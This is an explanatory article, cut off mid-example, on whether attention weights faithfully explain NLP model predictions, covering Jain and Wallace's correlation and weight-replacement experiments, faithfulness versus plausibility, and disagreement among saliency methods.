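# Is attention an explanation? The debate in natural language processing and its faithfulness tests

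## Attention weights and what it means for them to explain a prediction

Attention is a component of neural networks that averages the vectors a network has computed for the positions of its input (one position per word, in the simplest case), giving some positions more weight than others. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced the mechanism for machine translation in 2014. To inspect their model, they plotted the weight it gave each source word when producing each word of the translation, and the largest weights often linked words that were translations of each other. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language, soon added attention to models that classify documents or answer questions, and they continued to plot the weights.

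Someone looking at a picture of attention weights may conclude that the words with the most weight are the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, disputed this with a series of experiments, and for about two years other researchers attacked, defended and refined their claim. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, show why the question matters in practice with the example of a program that reads a prisoner's court documents and recommends for or against bail. If its recommendation rests on words that indicate race, someone needs to find that out, and a picture that highlights other words would hide it.

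### From words to a prediction

Most of the 2019 experiments used a model small enough to trace from input to output. Suppose it takes a film review and outputs the probability that the review is favourable.

The model first replaces each word with a vector xₜ, a list of numbers (300 in most of Jain and Wallace's models). An encoder then turns the word vectors into hidden states, one vector hₜ for each position t. The encoder in these experiments was usually a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text once in each direction and carries forward a memory of the words it has already processed. The hidden state at "waste" therefore also contains information about the words around it.

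Attention comes next. A small scoring function gives each hidden state a score eₜ, and researchers commonly use one of two formulas. Additive scoring is

eₜ = v · tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂q)

where training sets the vector v and the matrices W₁ and W₂, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The vector q is the query, against which the model compares the hidden states. In question answering it encodes the question. A lone film review comes with no question, and in that case, as Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, explain, q is either one more vector that the model learns or drops out of the formula. Scaled dot-product scoring needs no extra parameters:

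eₜ = (hₜ · q) / √m

with m the number of entries in each vector. The score is high where the hidden state points in the same direction as the query. A softmax then converts the scores into the attention weights:

aₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₛ exp(eₛ)

The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. Finally the model adds up the hidden states in proportion to their weights and hands the result to a classifier:

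c = Σₜ aₜhₜ  and  ŷ = σ(θ · c)

Here θ is another learned vector, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. (With more than two classes a second softmax takes its place.)

If the words in the review "a waste of time" receive scores of 0, 3, −1 and 1, the softmax turns them into weights of about 0.04, 0.83, 0.02 and 0.11. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, the two-point lead of "waste" over "time" becomes a weight more than seven times as large. Modest differences in score can therefore produce very uneven weights.

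The only supervision the model receives is the label of each training review, favourable or unfavourable, which does not indicate which words deserve weight. Training adjusts the encoder, the scoring function and the classifier together until the predictions fit the labels. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, place some emphasis on the fact that the component producing the weights is trained jointly with the rest of the model.

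Transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, use attention many times. In self-attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. The match between one position's query and another's key sets the weight on that other position's value, and the model uses these weights to average the values (Politecnico di Torino lecture slides, 2026). Each layer runs several such "heads" side by side, so BERT-base, a widely used transformer from 2018 with 12 layers of 12 heads, produces 144 grids of weights for one text. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes tools that display these grids head by head or across layers.

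### The heatmap and its usual reading

A heatmap of the small model's attention shows the text with each word shaded by the weight at its position, darker for larger weights. The first figure in Jain and Wallace's paper does this for an unfavourable film review that includes the phrase "what a waste of time". The model outputs 0.01, a confident negative, and the dark shading is on "waste".

Almost anyone who sees this heatmap will conclude that the model judged the review negative largely because of the word "waste". Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the same inference for a positive review, where a model might put large weights on "loved" and "good" and small ones on "the" and "movie". Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, state the inference more exactly as a ranking, in which position i mattered more to the output than position j if it has more attention. Readers usually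 also assume that the prediction depends on the weights, so that a model that had put its weight on quite different words would have made a different prediction. Jain and Wallace challenge this last assumption by showing a second heatmap next to the first, with the weight on other words and the output still at 0.01.

Two steps in this reading deserve a closer look, because neither follows from the formulas. The shading falls on words, whereas the weights belong to hidden states, which the encoder has already mixed. And a weight is only one of two factors in what a position contributes. Since c is a sum, the quantity inside the classifier splits up by position:

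θ · c = Σₜ aₜ (θ · hₜ)

A position with a large weight contributes little if its hidden state has only a small component along the classifier's direction θ. Suppose that θ · hₜ is −1 at "waste" and −8 at "time". With the weights above, "waste" then contributes −0.83 and "time" roughly −0.9, although the heatmap shows "waste" nearly black and "time" pale. Attention weights are also never negative, so the shading alone cannot show whether a word pushed the prediction up or down.

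The usual reading could still be right, because training might well produce models in which large weights do go with large contributions. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

To interpret the experiments, we first need to say what an explanation should achieve. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction.

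Wiegreffe and Pinter use a weather forecast to illustrate the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. A system that predicts rain could explain its forecast by citing cloud formations and air pressure, which sounds right, or by saying that the god of thunder is angry. If the system really bases its forecasts on the god of thunder, the second explanation is the faithful one, and the system's developers badly need to know that.

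Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the opposite case, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds sensible but has nothing to do with how the model works. The judge takes the explanation for the model's reasoning and acts on it. They argue that for a use like this, such an explanation may be the worst outcome.

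The "waste" heatmap is plausible, since a human reader would underline the same word, but that is not evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation can't establish whether it is faithful, because anyone able to tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions whose heatmaps highlight content words, and they would do better at their task, even though every heatmap would be unfaithful by design.

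Faithfulness also doesn't depend on whether the model is correct. Serrano and Smith count a model as interpretable even when it misclassifies a review, if the explanation identifies what caused the error.

Jain and Wallace, like Serrano and Smith, were concerned with faithfulness. Researchers in the debate came to disagree about what faithfulness requires, particularly whether it requires exclusivity, meaning that no very different set of weights could give the same prediction.

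### Measures of importance and distance

If human judgement cannot settle whether attention explains a prediction, the evidence has to come from the model. The experimenters used two measures of a word's importance that do not rely on attention, and three ways of comparing sets of numbers.

Gradient importance is the rate at which the output changes when a word's input vector changes very slightly, which is the size of the derivative of ŷ with respect to xₜ. If a tiny change to the vector of "waste" moves the output ten times as far as an equal change to the vector of "of", then "waste" has ten times the gradient importance. Bastings and Filippova caution that the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a change in the word, and that to estimate how much the word contributed as it stands, one should multiply the gradient by the word's vector.

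Leave-one-out importance is measured by deleting one word, running the model again and recording how far the output moves. If a review scores 0.01 with "waste" in it and 0.41 without, the leave-one-out importance of "waste" is 0.40. Zhao and colleagues note that the method's weakness is that it treats words as independent of each other. In a review that contains both "waste" and "awful", deleting either one may change the output very little because the other still indicates that the review is negative.

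To compare attention with one of these measures, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of a text by each and computed Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. In "a waste of time", the attention weights give the order waste, time, a, of. If gradient importance gives waste, a, time, of, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs, and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

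The remaining two measures compare distributions, that is, sets of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far a prediction has moved:

TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σᵢ |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|

where i runs over the classes. If the probabilities of "favourable" and "unfavourable" go from 0.01 and 0.99 to 0.03 and 0.97, the TVD is half of 0.02 + 0.02, which is 0.02. With only two classes it is simply the change in the probability of either one.

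Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) mostly serves to compare two sets of attention weights, a and b. One takes their average m = (a + b)/2 and computes

JSD(a, b) = ½ KL(a ‖ m) + ½ KL(b ‖ m),  where KL(p ‖ m) = Σₜ pₜ ln(pₜ/mₜ)

The JSD is 0 for identical weights and ln 2, about 0.69, for weights that share no position. The JSD between the four-word review's weights and uniform weights of 0.25 is about 0.20. If all the weight moves to "of", the JSD from the original weights rises to about 0.65, close to the maximum.

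Much of the later argument depends on considering these two numbers together. A high JSD with a TVD near zero means that the weights have changed almost completely while the prediction has barely changed, as in Jain and Wallace's pair of heatmaps.

### The exchange from 2019 to 2021

Jain and Wallace made their claim in early 2019 and presented it that June in Minneapolis, at the North American conference on computational linguistics. Wiegreffe and Pinter first responded with a post on Medium. Jain and Wallace took an active part in the public discussion that followed, and after the conference they uploaded a revised version of their paper that addressed some of the objections. Wiegreffe and Pinter's full reply responded to this revised version, and they built their experiments on the code that Jain and Wallace had released.

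Serrano and Smith worked on the same problem independently, and their paper also appeared in June 2019. Jain and Wallace had tested attention as an account of the whole model, from words to output. Serrano and Smith tested only the narrower claim that the weights correctly rank the hidden states by their importance to later layers. Wiegreffe and Pinter presented their reply, whose title negates Jain and Wallace's, at a conference in Hong Kong in November 2019.

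The discussion then broadened. Some researchers asked whether the output of a transformer's attention head even determines its weights. Others, including Jacovi and Goldberg in April 2020, turned to definitions. In October 2020, Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone should use attention to find out which words mattered when gradient and deletion methods exist for that purpose. Other researchers accepted that ordinary attention was unreliable and tried to fix it. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (May 2021) is one example, and it judges success by deleting the words an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the model's decision changes. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (October 2021), a review of the field, still described a growing debate. It framed the debate much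 as Jain and Wallace had: attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

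## Comparing attention with other measures of word importance

If attention weights explain a prediction, the words with the largest weights should also rank as important by measures that do not use attention. Jain and Wallace tested this by ranking the words of each text by attention, gradient importance and leave-one-out importance, and comparing the rankings.

### How the correlation test works

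For each text in the test set, the trained model first predicts ŷ as usual, and the experimenters record the attention weights.

Next they compute the gradients. Jain and Wallace represent each word as a vector with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, all of them 0 except for a 1 at the word itself, and the model's first layer turns this into the word vector xₜ. They record the size of the derivative of ŷ with respect to that one non-zero entry. By the chain rule this equals

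gₜ = |xₜ · ∂ŷ/∂xₜ|

which is the gradient multiplied by the word's own vector, with the sign removed. The measure therefore already includes the multiplication that Bastings and Filippova recommend for estimating a word's contribution.

During this step the attention weights stay fixed. A small change to the vector of "waste" alters the hidden states and, through the scores, the attention weights, and both changes can affect the output. Jain and Wallace excluded the second effect because they wanted to know how strongly the output responds to a word while the model gives that word exactly the attention shown in the heatmap. One could object that this leaves out part of what a word does, which is to attract attention. Leave-one-out importance avoids the problem because the model recomputes its attention weights after each deletion. The two measures gave similar results, so the fixed weights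 are unlikely to be the cause of the low correlations.

The last step is to compute Kendall's tau between the attention weights and each list of importances, then average it over the texts. The table gives results for the BiLSTM with additive attention, with a range where results differ between a dataset's classes.

| Dataset and task | Average words per text | Tau with gradients | Texts where that tau is significant | Tau with deletion |
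|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of single sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.38 to 0.40 | 58 to 59% | 0.33 to 0.34 |
| IMDB (sentiment of whole film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 99 to 100% | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 115 | 0.08 to 0.13 | 31 to 48% | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Hospital discharge notes (diabetes or not) | 1,858 | 0.38 to 0.47 | 100% | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 761 | 0.20 | 99% | 0.16 |
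| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 14 | 0.36 to 0.42 | 46 to 57% | 0.43 to 0.44 |

If there are no ties, two rankings put a share of (1 + tau)/2 of the word pairs in the same order. A tau of 0.40 means that attention and gradients order 70% of the pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. The share is 60% on CNN and only 54% on one of the two newsgroup classes. For the review with "what a waste of time", tau was 0.29.

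Jain and Wallace compared gradients and deletion directly, because a low correlation with attention would mean little if those two measures correlated just as poorly with each other. On average across the datasets, deletion's correlation with gradients was more than 0.2 higher than its correlation with attention, and gradients' correlation with deletion was about 0.25 higher than their correlation with attention. SNLI was the exception, where deletion correlated about as well with attention as with gradients.

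Jain and Wallace saw better agreement where a few words indicate the positive class, citing tweets about drug side effects and the diabetes notes as examples. Their results support this for the tweets, where the correlation with deletion rises from 0.29 in the negative class to 0.40 in the positive class, but not for diabetes, where it falls from 0.44 to 0.38.

### Why a correlation can be significant and still weak

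On CNN, the correlation between attention and gradients is significant in 99% of texts even though it averages only 0.20. Significance means that unrelated rankings would seldom produce a tau this far from zero, and how far from zero they stray depends on the number of words. For n words without ties, the standard deviation of tau between unrelated rankings is

√[2(2n + 5) / 9n(n − 1)]

A 19-word sentence from SST needs a tau of about 0.33 to reach the 5% significance level, whereas a 761-word news article needs only about 0.05. In a long document, we can therefore be nearly certain that attention and gradients are related even when the relation is far too weak for one to stand in for the other. Jain and Wallace give the same explanation for the consistently significant results on long texts.

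Kendall's tau has another weakness that makes attention look worse. It counts every pair of words equally, including the many pairs in which neither word matters. If only ten words affect the prediction in a review of 179 words, the average length on IMDB, then 14,196 of the 15,931 pairs consist of two unimportant words. If attention and gradients ranked the ten important words identically and above all the others, but ordered the remaining 169 at random, tau would average only about 0.11, even though a developer looking at the two heatmaps would consider them the same.

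Jain and Wallace acknowledged this problem and gave two reasons to think it didn't explain their results. Noise from unimportant words should lower the correlation between gradients and deletion just as much, and it didn't. Attention also correlated much better with both measures in models whose encoder does not mix words. These are good arguments against random noise as the whole explanation, but attention could still differ from the other measures mainly at the bottom of the ranking. Gradients and deletion may both register the same tiny effects of "the" and "of", and so agree there too. Jain and Wallace conceded that agreement on the top few words might be strong. They also wrote that how high the correlation should be is subjective, and that neither gradients nor deletion should count as the ground truth.

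### Whether the other measures agree with each other

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to other experiments in the paper but accepted the correlation test, as Chaszczewicz notes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to challenge the test systematically. By then, several papers had presented a higher correlation with gradient methods as proof that they had made attention more faithful. Neely and colleagues called this practice "agreement as evaluation" and asked whether established methods would pass the same test when compared with each other.

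They chose five methods that assign an importance to each word:

- LIME removes random sets of words from the text, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear formula to them, whose coefficients serve as importances.
- Integrated Gradients addresses the problem that the gradient can be near zero at the actual input, because the model is already so confident that small changes no longer matter. It averages the gradient over many steps between an uninformative baseline text and the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
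- DeepLIFT compares the activations inside the network with those that a reference input produces.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT.

The experimenters applied these methods to Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of the transformer BERT. For DistilBERT, they combined the attention of all layers using attention rollout, which follows the weights from layer to layer and produces one number per word. They trained each model three times from different random starts on each of five datasets (two of single texts and three of sentence pairs) and explained 500 test texts each time.

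On the BiLSTM, the five methods had a mean tau of 0.43 with each other and 0.18 with attention. Both figures leave out comparisons between a SHAP method and the method it builds on. The result repeats Jain and Wallace's finding with newer methods. On DistilBERT, the five methods' mean tau with attention was almost unchanged, at 0.17, but their mean tau with each other fell to 0.11. On film-review sentences, for instance, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 with the BiLSTM and 0.05 with DistilBERT. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had a tau of only 0.28 across both models.

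Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods is not a measure of quality unless someone already knows the correct ranking. If agreement were the right standard, at most one of these methods could be close to correct about DistilBERT.

The individual results behind these averages partly support Jain and Wallace. On the sentiment datasets with the BiLSTM, the five methods agree fairly well with each other and poorly with attention, so they offer some standard for judging attention. They offer no such standard on SNLI, where attention had a tau of 0.32 with DeepLIFT, while LIME, a method designed for explanation, had a tau of only 0.17 with DeepLIFT. This fits the exception that Jain and Wallace found on SNLI in 2019.

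A year later, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) added examples of low correlations in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. In one sentence from a film review, almost every method highlights the word "technically", and a reader would call the heatmaps similar, but the average tau is 0.01 because the methods disagree mostly about words that nobody would look at. In a second example, where DistilBERT decides whether one sentence implies another, the average tau is 0.05 and the methods really do highlight different words, so tau can't distinguish between the two cases.

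Neely and colleagues also doubted that one correct ranking exists. If two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, it is unclear which word should rank higher. They suggested that practitioners try several methods and have people check which explanations match human intuition, possibly along with diagnostic tests. The human check is a weak remedy because it selects for plausible explanations, which may not be faithful.

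Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured disagreement without the noise from unimportant words. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met explanations that contradicted each other. Most looked only at the top five to ten features, and hardly any compared raw importance values. The researchers therefore defined measures for the top k features. Feature agreement is the share of the top k that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features in the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts only those that push the prediction in the same direction.

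Their text experiment used a recurrent classifier of news topics and six explanation methods, not including attention, with k = 11, a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but this overstates the disagreement, because one extra word at the top of a list shifts every later word out of position. Feature agreement is a fairer measure. It reached 0.61 for one of the better pairs, the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input, compared with 0.25 on average for two random selections of 11 words from 44. Even these two closely related methods share only about seven of their eleven top words, so disagreement among methods is not just an artefact of Kendall's tau.

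In a second study, the researchers showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts reoffending and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

More recent work looks for the causes of these disagreements rather than counting them. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares six methods on an older and a newer BERT-based classifier and looks for biases that come from the method itself, such as a tendency to give importance to certain words or positions in the text. The method whose explanations differed most from the others was also the most biased. In the older model, position bias appeared mostly near the end of the text. A method that disagrees with the others may therefore deserve some suspicion, but this does not show that methods which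 agree are right.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that most reported disagreements arise because the methods compute different things, and so don't contradict each other. To contradict each other, two methods would need the same rule for what the model outputs when some words are missing, the same baseline to stand in for the missing words, the same path from baseline to input, and the same way of sampling altered texts. A plain gradient and a SHAP estimate based on deleting words differ on these points, so their results should be expected to differ. The paper also cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties at once, so better engineering won't remove every conflict.

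### What attention, gradients and LIME compute

For one small transformer, the differences can be written out exactly. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a text classifier with a single attention layer. With one head, each word has a value vₜ = Vxₜ and a key kₜ = Kxₜ, where V and K are learned matrices. The query q comes from a special classification token, the scores are eₜ = (q · kₜ)/√m, and the output is

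f = θ · c,  with c = Σₜ aₜvₜ

A positive f means a positive review. The attention explanation of a word is simply aₜ. (With several heads, one takes the average or the maximum of their weights, and these two can already give quite different heatmaps.)

The gradient has two parts:

∂f/∂xₜ = aₜVᵀθ + (aₜ/√m) [θ · (vₜ − c)] Kᵀq

The first describes how a change in the word alters its value while its weight stays the same. The second describes how the change alters the weights. If the word attracts more weight, it takes that weight from other positions, and this affects the output only to the extent that its value differs from the average c. Multiplying by the word vector gives the gradient-times-input importance:

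xₜ · ∂f/∂xₜ = aₜ(θ · vₜ) + aₜeₜ [θ · (vₜ − c)]

Jain and Wallace's decision to hold the weights fixed amounts to deleting the second term.

LIME replaces the words it removes with a placeholder. For long texts in which no word repeats, Lopardo and colleagues prove that its coefficient is approximately

βₜ ≈ (3/2) [aₜ(θ · vₜ) − a′ₜ(θ · v′ₜ)]

where a′ₜ and v′ₜ are the weight and value at that position in a text made up entirely of placeholders. In their experiments the formula also matched LIME's real output well for a review of 99 words with repetitions.

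The phrase "a waste of time" from the previous section shows how much these quantities can differ. The scores are still 0, 3, −1 and 1, and we assume that θ · vₜ is −1 for "waste", −8 for "time" and 0 for the other two words. We also assume that the placeholder contributes nothing, and we apply the LIME formula although the text is too short for it.

| Word | Attention | Gradient × input, weights fixed | Gradient × input | LIME |
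|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| waste | 0.83 | −0.83 | +0.99 | −1.25 |
| of | 0.02 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |
| time | 0.11 | −0.90 | −1.60 | −1.35 |

Attention ranks "waste" far above "time", while the other columns put "time" first. None of the columns is wrong, because they measure different things. The full gradient gives "waste" a positive sign because strengthening the word slightly would draw weight away from "time", which is much more negative, and so raise the output. LIME measures the effect of removing the word, and gives "waste" a negative score.

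All the formulas contain aₜ as a factor, and Lopardo and colleagues think this explains part of the correlation experimenters find between attention and gradients. The formulas for the gradient and LIME also contain θ · vₜ, which a heatmap leaves out. They conclude that gradients and LIME are more informative than attention weights. Their proofs cover only one layer without further non-linear steps, and they warn that the approximations may not hold in deeper models.

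*Contribution Weights* (2026) reports similar evidence from larger models. It measures a word's importance in large language models as the product of three factors: the attention weight, the relative length of the value vector, and how closely that vector aligns with the attention layer's output. In interventions on several models, this measure identified the critical words better than measures based on attention alone.

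### Support and opposition

Jain and Wallace removed the signs from the gradients and measured only the size of the change after a deletion, so their correlation test doesn't show how much it matters that attention weights have no sign. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a test that does.

The test takes the word x\* with the largest explanation weight, ignoring signs, and removes it from the text. It then computes the change in the model's confidence in the class it originally predicted:

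ΔC = f(x) − f(x without x\*)

A positive ΔC means the word supported the prediction, and a negative ΔC means the word opposed it. A violation occurs when ΔC and the explanation weight have opposite signs. Attention weights are all positive, so attention produces a violation whenever removing the most attended word makes the model more confident. The researchers removed words in three ways (deleting them, setting their attention to zero, or replacing them with a mask) and averaged the results.

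They illustrate the problem with a customer review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model predicts that the review is negative. Attention can mark both phrases only as reasons for the prediction, even though "good service" is evidence against it.

The table shows how often violations occurred on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news topics (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0). The gradient here is the derivative of the output with respect to the attention weight. In the simple model from the previous section, this derivative is θ · hₜ, so multiplying it by the weight gives exactly the contribution aₜ(θ · hₜ).

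| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to indicate direction is crucial, but attention multiplied by the size of the gradient (the last row) has no sign either, and it produces far fewer violations than attention alone. Much of the improvement must therefore come from choosing a different top word, one that affects the output. The test also counts a violation however small the change in confidence is, and a word with almost no influence will fall on the wrong side of zero about half the time by chance. A violation rate of 0.31 on Yelp means that in nearly a third of cases the most attended word gave the prediction no support,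 though the word may have opposed it only slightly.

Multiplying attention by a gradient does not solve the problem for every model. The violation rate of attention × gradient was about 14 percentage points higher on transformers than on the simpler models, and almost all methods did worse as the researchers added layers. The violation rate of Integrated Gradients was 4% on one model and 23% on another.

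### Saliency methods instead of attention

Bastings and Filippova thought that the debate had overlooked an obvious alternative to attention, saliency methods. In most papers, the goal of an attention heatmap was to find the words most relevant to a prediction, and the intended user, usually unstated, was a developer who needed a faithful account of the model. They argued that there is no case for using attention for that goal and user, because researchers had already designed saliency methods for this purpose. These include gradient methods, deletion, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the words.

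Bastings and Filippova favor saliency methods over attention mainly because saliency methods typically take account of the entire computation from the input words to the output. Attention weights describe a single point in that computation, after the encoder may have mixed information from different words and before the classifier has used the result. Lopardo and colleagues' formulas make the point about the classifier precise. Bastings and Filippova also point out that if gradients are good enough to judge attention by in the correlation test, one might as well use the gradients.

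Attention is usually defended as convenient because the weights are available as soon as the model has run. Bastings and Filippova reply that computing the gradient takes one line of code and one additional backward pass. Deleting words one at a time takes more computation, because the model must run once for each word and once for the full text, but it is still feasible for short inputs. Bastings and Filippova also cite a 2019 study by Ding and colleagues, which found that saliency methods matched words to their translations better than attention did, even though attention heatmaps began in translation.

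The disagreement results weaken this advice but don't restore the case for attention. "Use a saliency method" is a clear instruction for a BiLSTM that classifies film reviews, where the choice of method changes the ranking only moderately. For DistilBERT, it leaves the developer with several rankings that barely correlate, and Bastings and Filippova deliberately endorsed no particular method. However, they based their argument on what the methods compute, not on whether they agree, so low correlations alone don't refute it. A developer can delete a word to see what would happen without it, or use the gradient to see the effect of small changes. It is much harder to say what a raw attention weight shows about the whole model.

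Saliency methods have also failed tests. Chaszczewicz describes a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised an image classifier's parameters or trained it on random labels. Either change should alter an explanation that depends on what the model has learned. Only two of the methods passed fully, and others produced much the same picture as they did for a normally trained model. Later researchers cautioned that such a failure may reflect the particular combination of network and task more than the method itself. Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that deleting a word to measure its importance can leave a text unlike anything in the training data, so that the output changes for that reason alone. They also acknowledged that a list of word importances is an explanation only in a narrow sense, because it leaves out how the words interact.

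In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) used attention to estimate which earlier words influence the text that a language model generates. Removing words and measuring the effect answers this question but takes a lot of computation, and averaging the attention of all heads is unreliable. So they removed words in a number of training examples and used the measured effects to learn how much each head's attention should count. Their method performed on par with methods that remove many words for every new text, and it needed much less computation. When they used it to cut less important passages from the material a model received along with a question, the model's answers improved.

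## Replacing the attention weights of a trained model

The correlation test is only as convincing as the gradients and deletions it compares attention against. Jain and Wallace also ran two experiments that need no second measure of importance. They replaced the attention weights a trained model had computed for a text and measured how much the prediction changed. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, different weights should change it. If the prediction stays the same, a heatmap of the replacement weights could equally be called its explanation, even though it may highlight quite different words.

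Both experiments run the encoder as usual and keep the hidden states hₜ fixed while changing the attention weights aₜ. They therefore test only the part of the model from the hidden states to the output.

### Shuffling the weights

In the first experiment, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled each text's attention weights across its positions 100 times. If the words in "a waste of time" had weights of 0.04, 0.83, 0.02 and 0.11, a shuffle might put 0.83 on "of" and 0.04 on "waste". They computed the TVD between each new prediction and the original, and recorded the median.

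The median change in output can be small simply because the model spreads its attention almost evenly, so that shuffling hardly alters the weights. Jain and Wallace therefore plotted the median change against the largest weight in each text. In many texts with a large top weight, shuffling barely changed the output, though a reader of heatmaps would expect a large change. For the film review with "what a waste of time", the median change was 0.006.

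Over many shuffles, every position receives the same average weight, 1/T in a text of T positions, so the score θ · c averages out to the plain mean of the contributions θ · hₜ. Shuffling therefore changes the prediction little if most of these contributions have the same sign and similar size. A BiLSTM can easily produce such hidden states, because it carries information from word to word. A small median is then evidence that the hidden states have similar effects on the classifier, so it matters little which of them get the weight.

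Also, a median of 0.006 means only that half of the shuffles moved the output by 0.006 or less. The other half may have moved it much further.

Shuffling the weights did affect some models. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the predictions on the CNN news questions were hard to manipulate by shuffling. That model has to pick one of the names in an article, so putting weight on the wrong name can presumably change the answer. Shuffling also caused large changes for hospital notes of patients with diabetes. Jain and Wallace again point to the few words that indicate the disease, and conjecture that the predicted probability drops when those words get too little attention. They describe this case as an exception.

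### Searching for the most different weights

Shuffling moves the existing weights around blindly. In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights that differ as much as possible from the original ones while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. For each text they looked for k alternatives a⁽¹⁾, …, a⁽ᵏ⁾ to the original weights a, by maximising

Σᵢ JSD(a⁽ⁱ⁾, a) + [1 / k(k − 1)] Σᵢ﹤ⱼ JSD(a⁽ⁱ⁾, a⁽ʲ⁾)

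subject to TVD(ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾, ŷ) ≤ ε for every i

where ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the prediction with the i-th alternative. The first sum rewards distance from the original weights. The second rewards distance among the alternatives, so that the search does not return the same weights k times. It counts for less, since it equals half the average JSD between pairs and can never exceed about 0.35.

They set ε, the largest change in the prediction they allowed, to 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. The limit is looser for question answering because the model spreads its probability over many possible answers, and small changes to each can add up to a sizeable TVD.

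In practice they replaced the strict limit with a penalty, which suits gradient-based optimisation better:

(500/k) Σᵢ max(0, TVD(ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾, ŷ) − ε)

This term has a plus sign in the paper, probably by mistake, since the penalty has to be subtracted from the quantity being maximised. With a single alternative, overshooting the limit by 0.01 lowers the objective by 5, whereas completely different weights raise it by at most 0.69. After the search, Jain and Wallace ran the classifier with each alternative, discarded those that moved the prediction by more than ε, and recorded the largest JSD among the rest.

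For many texts this JSD came close to its ceiling of 0.69, so the alternative had almost no attended position in common with the original. One might expect such weights to be harder to find when the original attention concentrates on one word. Jain and Wallace did see a trend in that direction, but it was weak, and every dataset contained many texts with a high top weight and a very different alternative. Notes of patients with diabetes were again the exception, with a low JSD, while notes of patients without it had a high one. (A low value is weaker evidence than a high one, because a search by gradient steps can miss alternatives that exist.)

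Jain and Wallace print one example heatmap for each of eight datasets, and in these examples the output changes by 0.001 to 0.006. Chaszczewicz uses one of them to explain the experiment. The model reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and answers the question "Where is Sandra?" Its original attention is on "garden" in Sandra's sentence. The adversarial attention is on "garden" in John's sentence, which is irrelevant to the question, but the output changes by only 0.003.

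This example is weaker than it looks. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that the alternative weights in the question-answering examples fall on another occurrence of the correct answer. The hidden state at a word usually retains much information about that word, so a model that attends to either "garden" should answer "garden". Still, the first heatmap would suggest to a developer that the model tracked Sandra, and the second that it confused her with John.

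### Why such weights are easy to find

A small example shows how different weights can give the same prediction. Suppose a text has three positions, whose contributions θ · hₜ to a binary classifier are 2, −1 and 0.5. The model's own weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the score is

0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1

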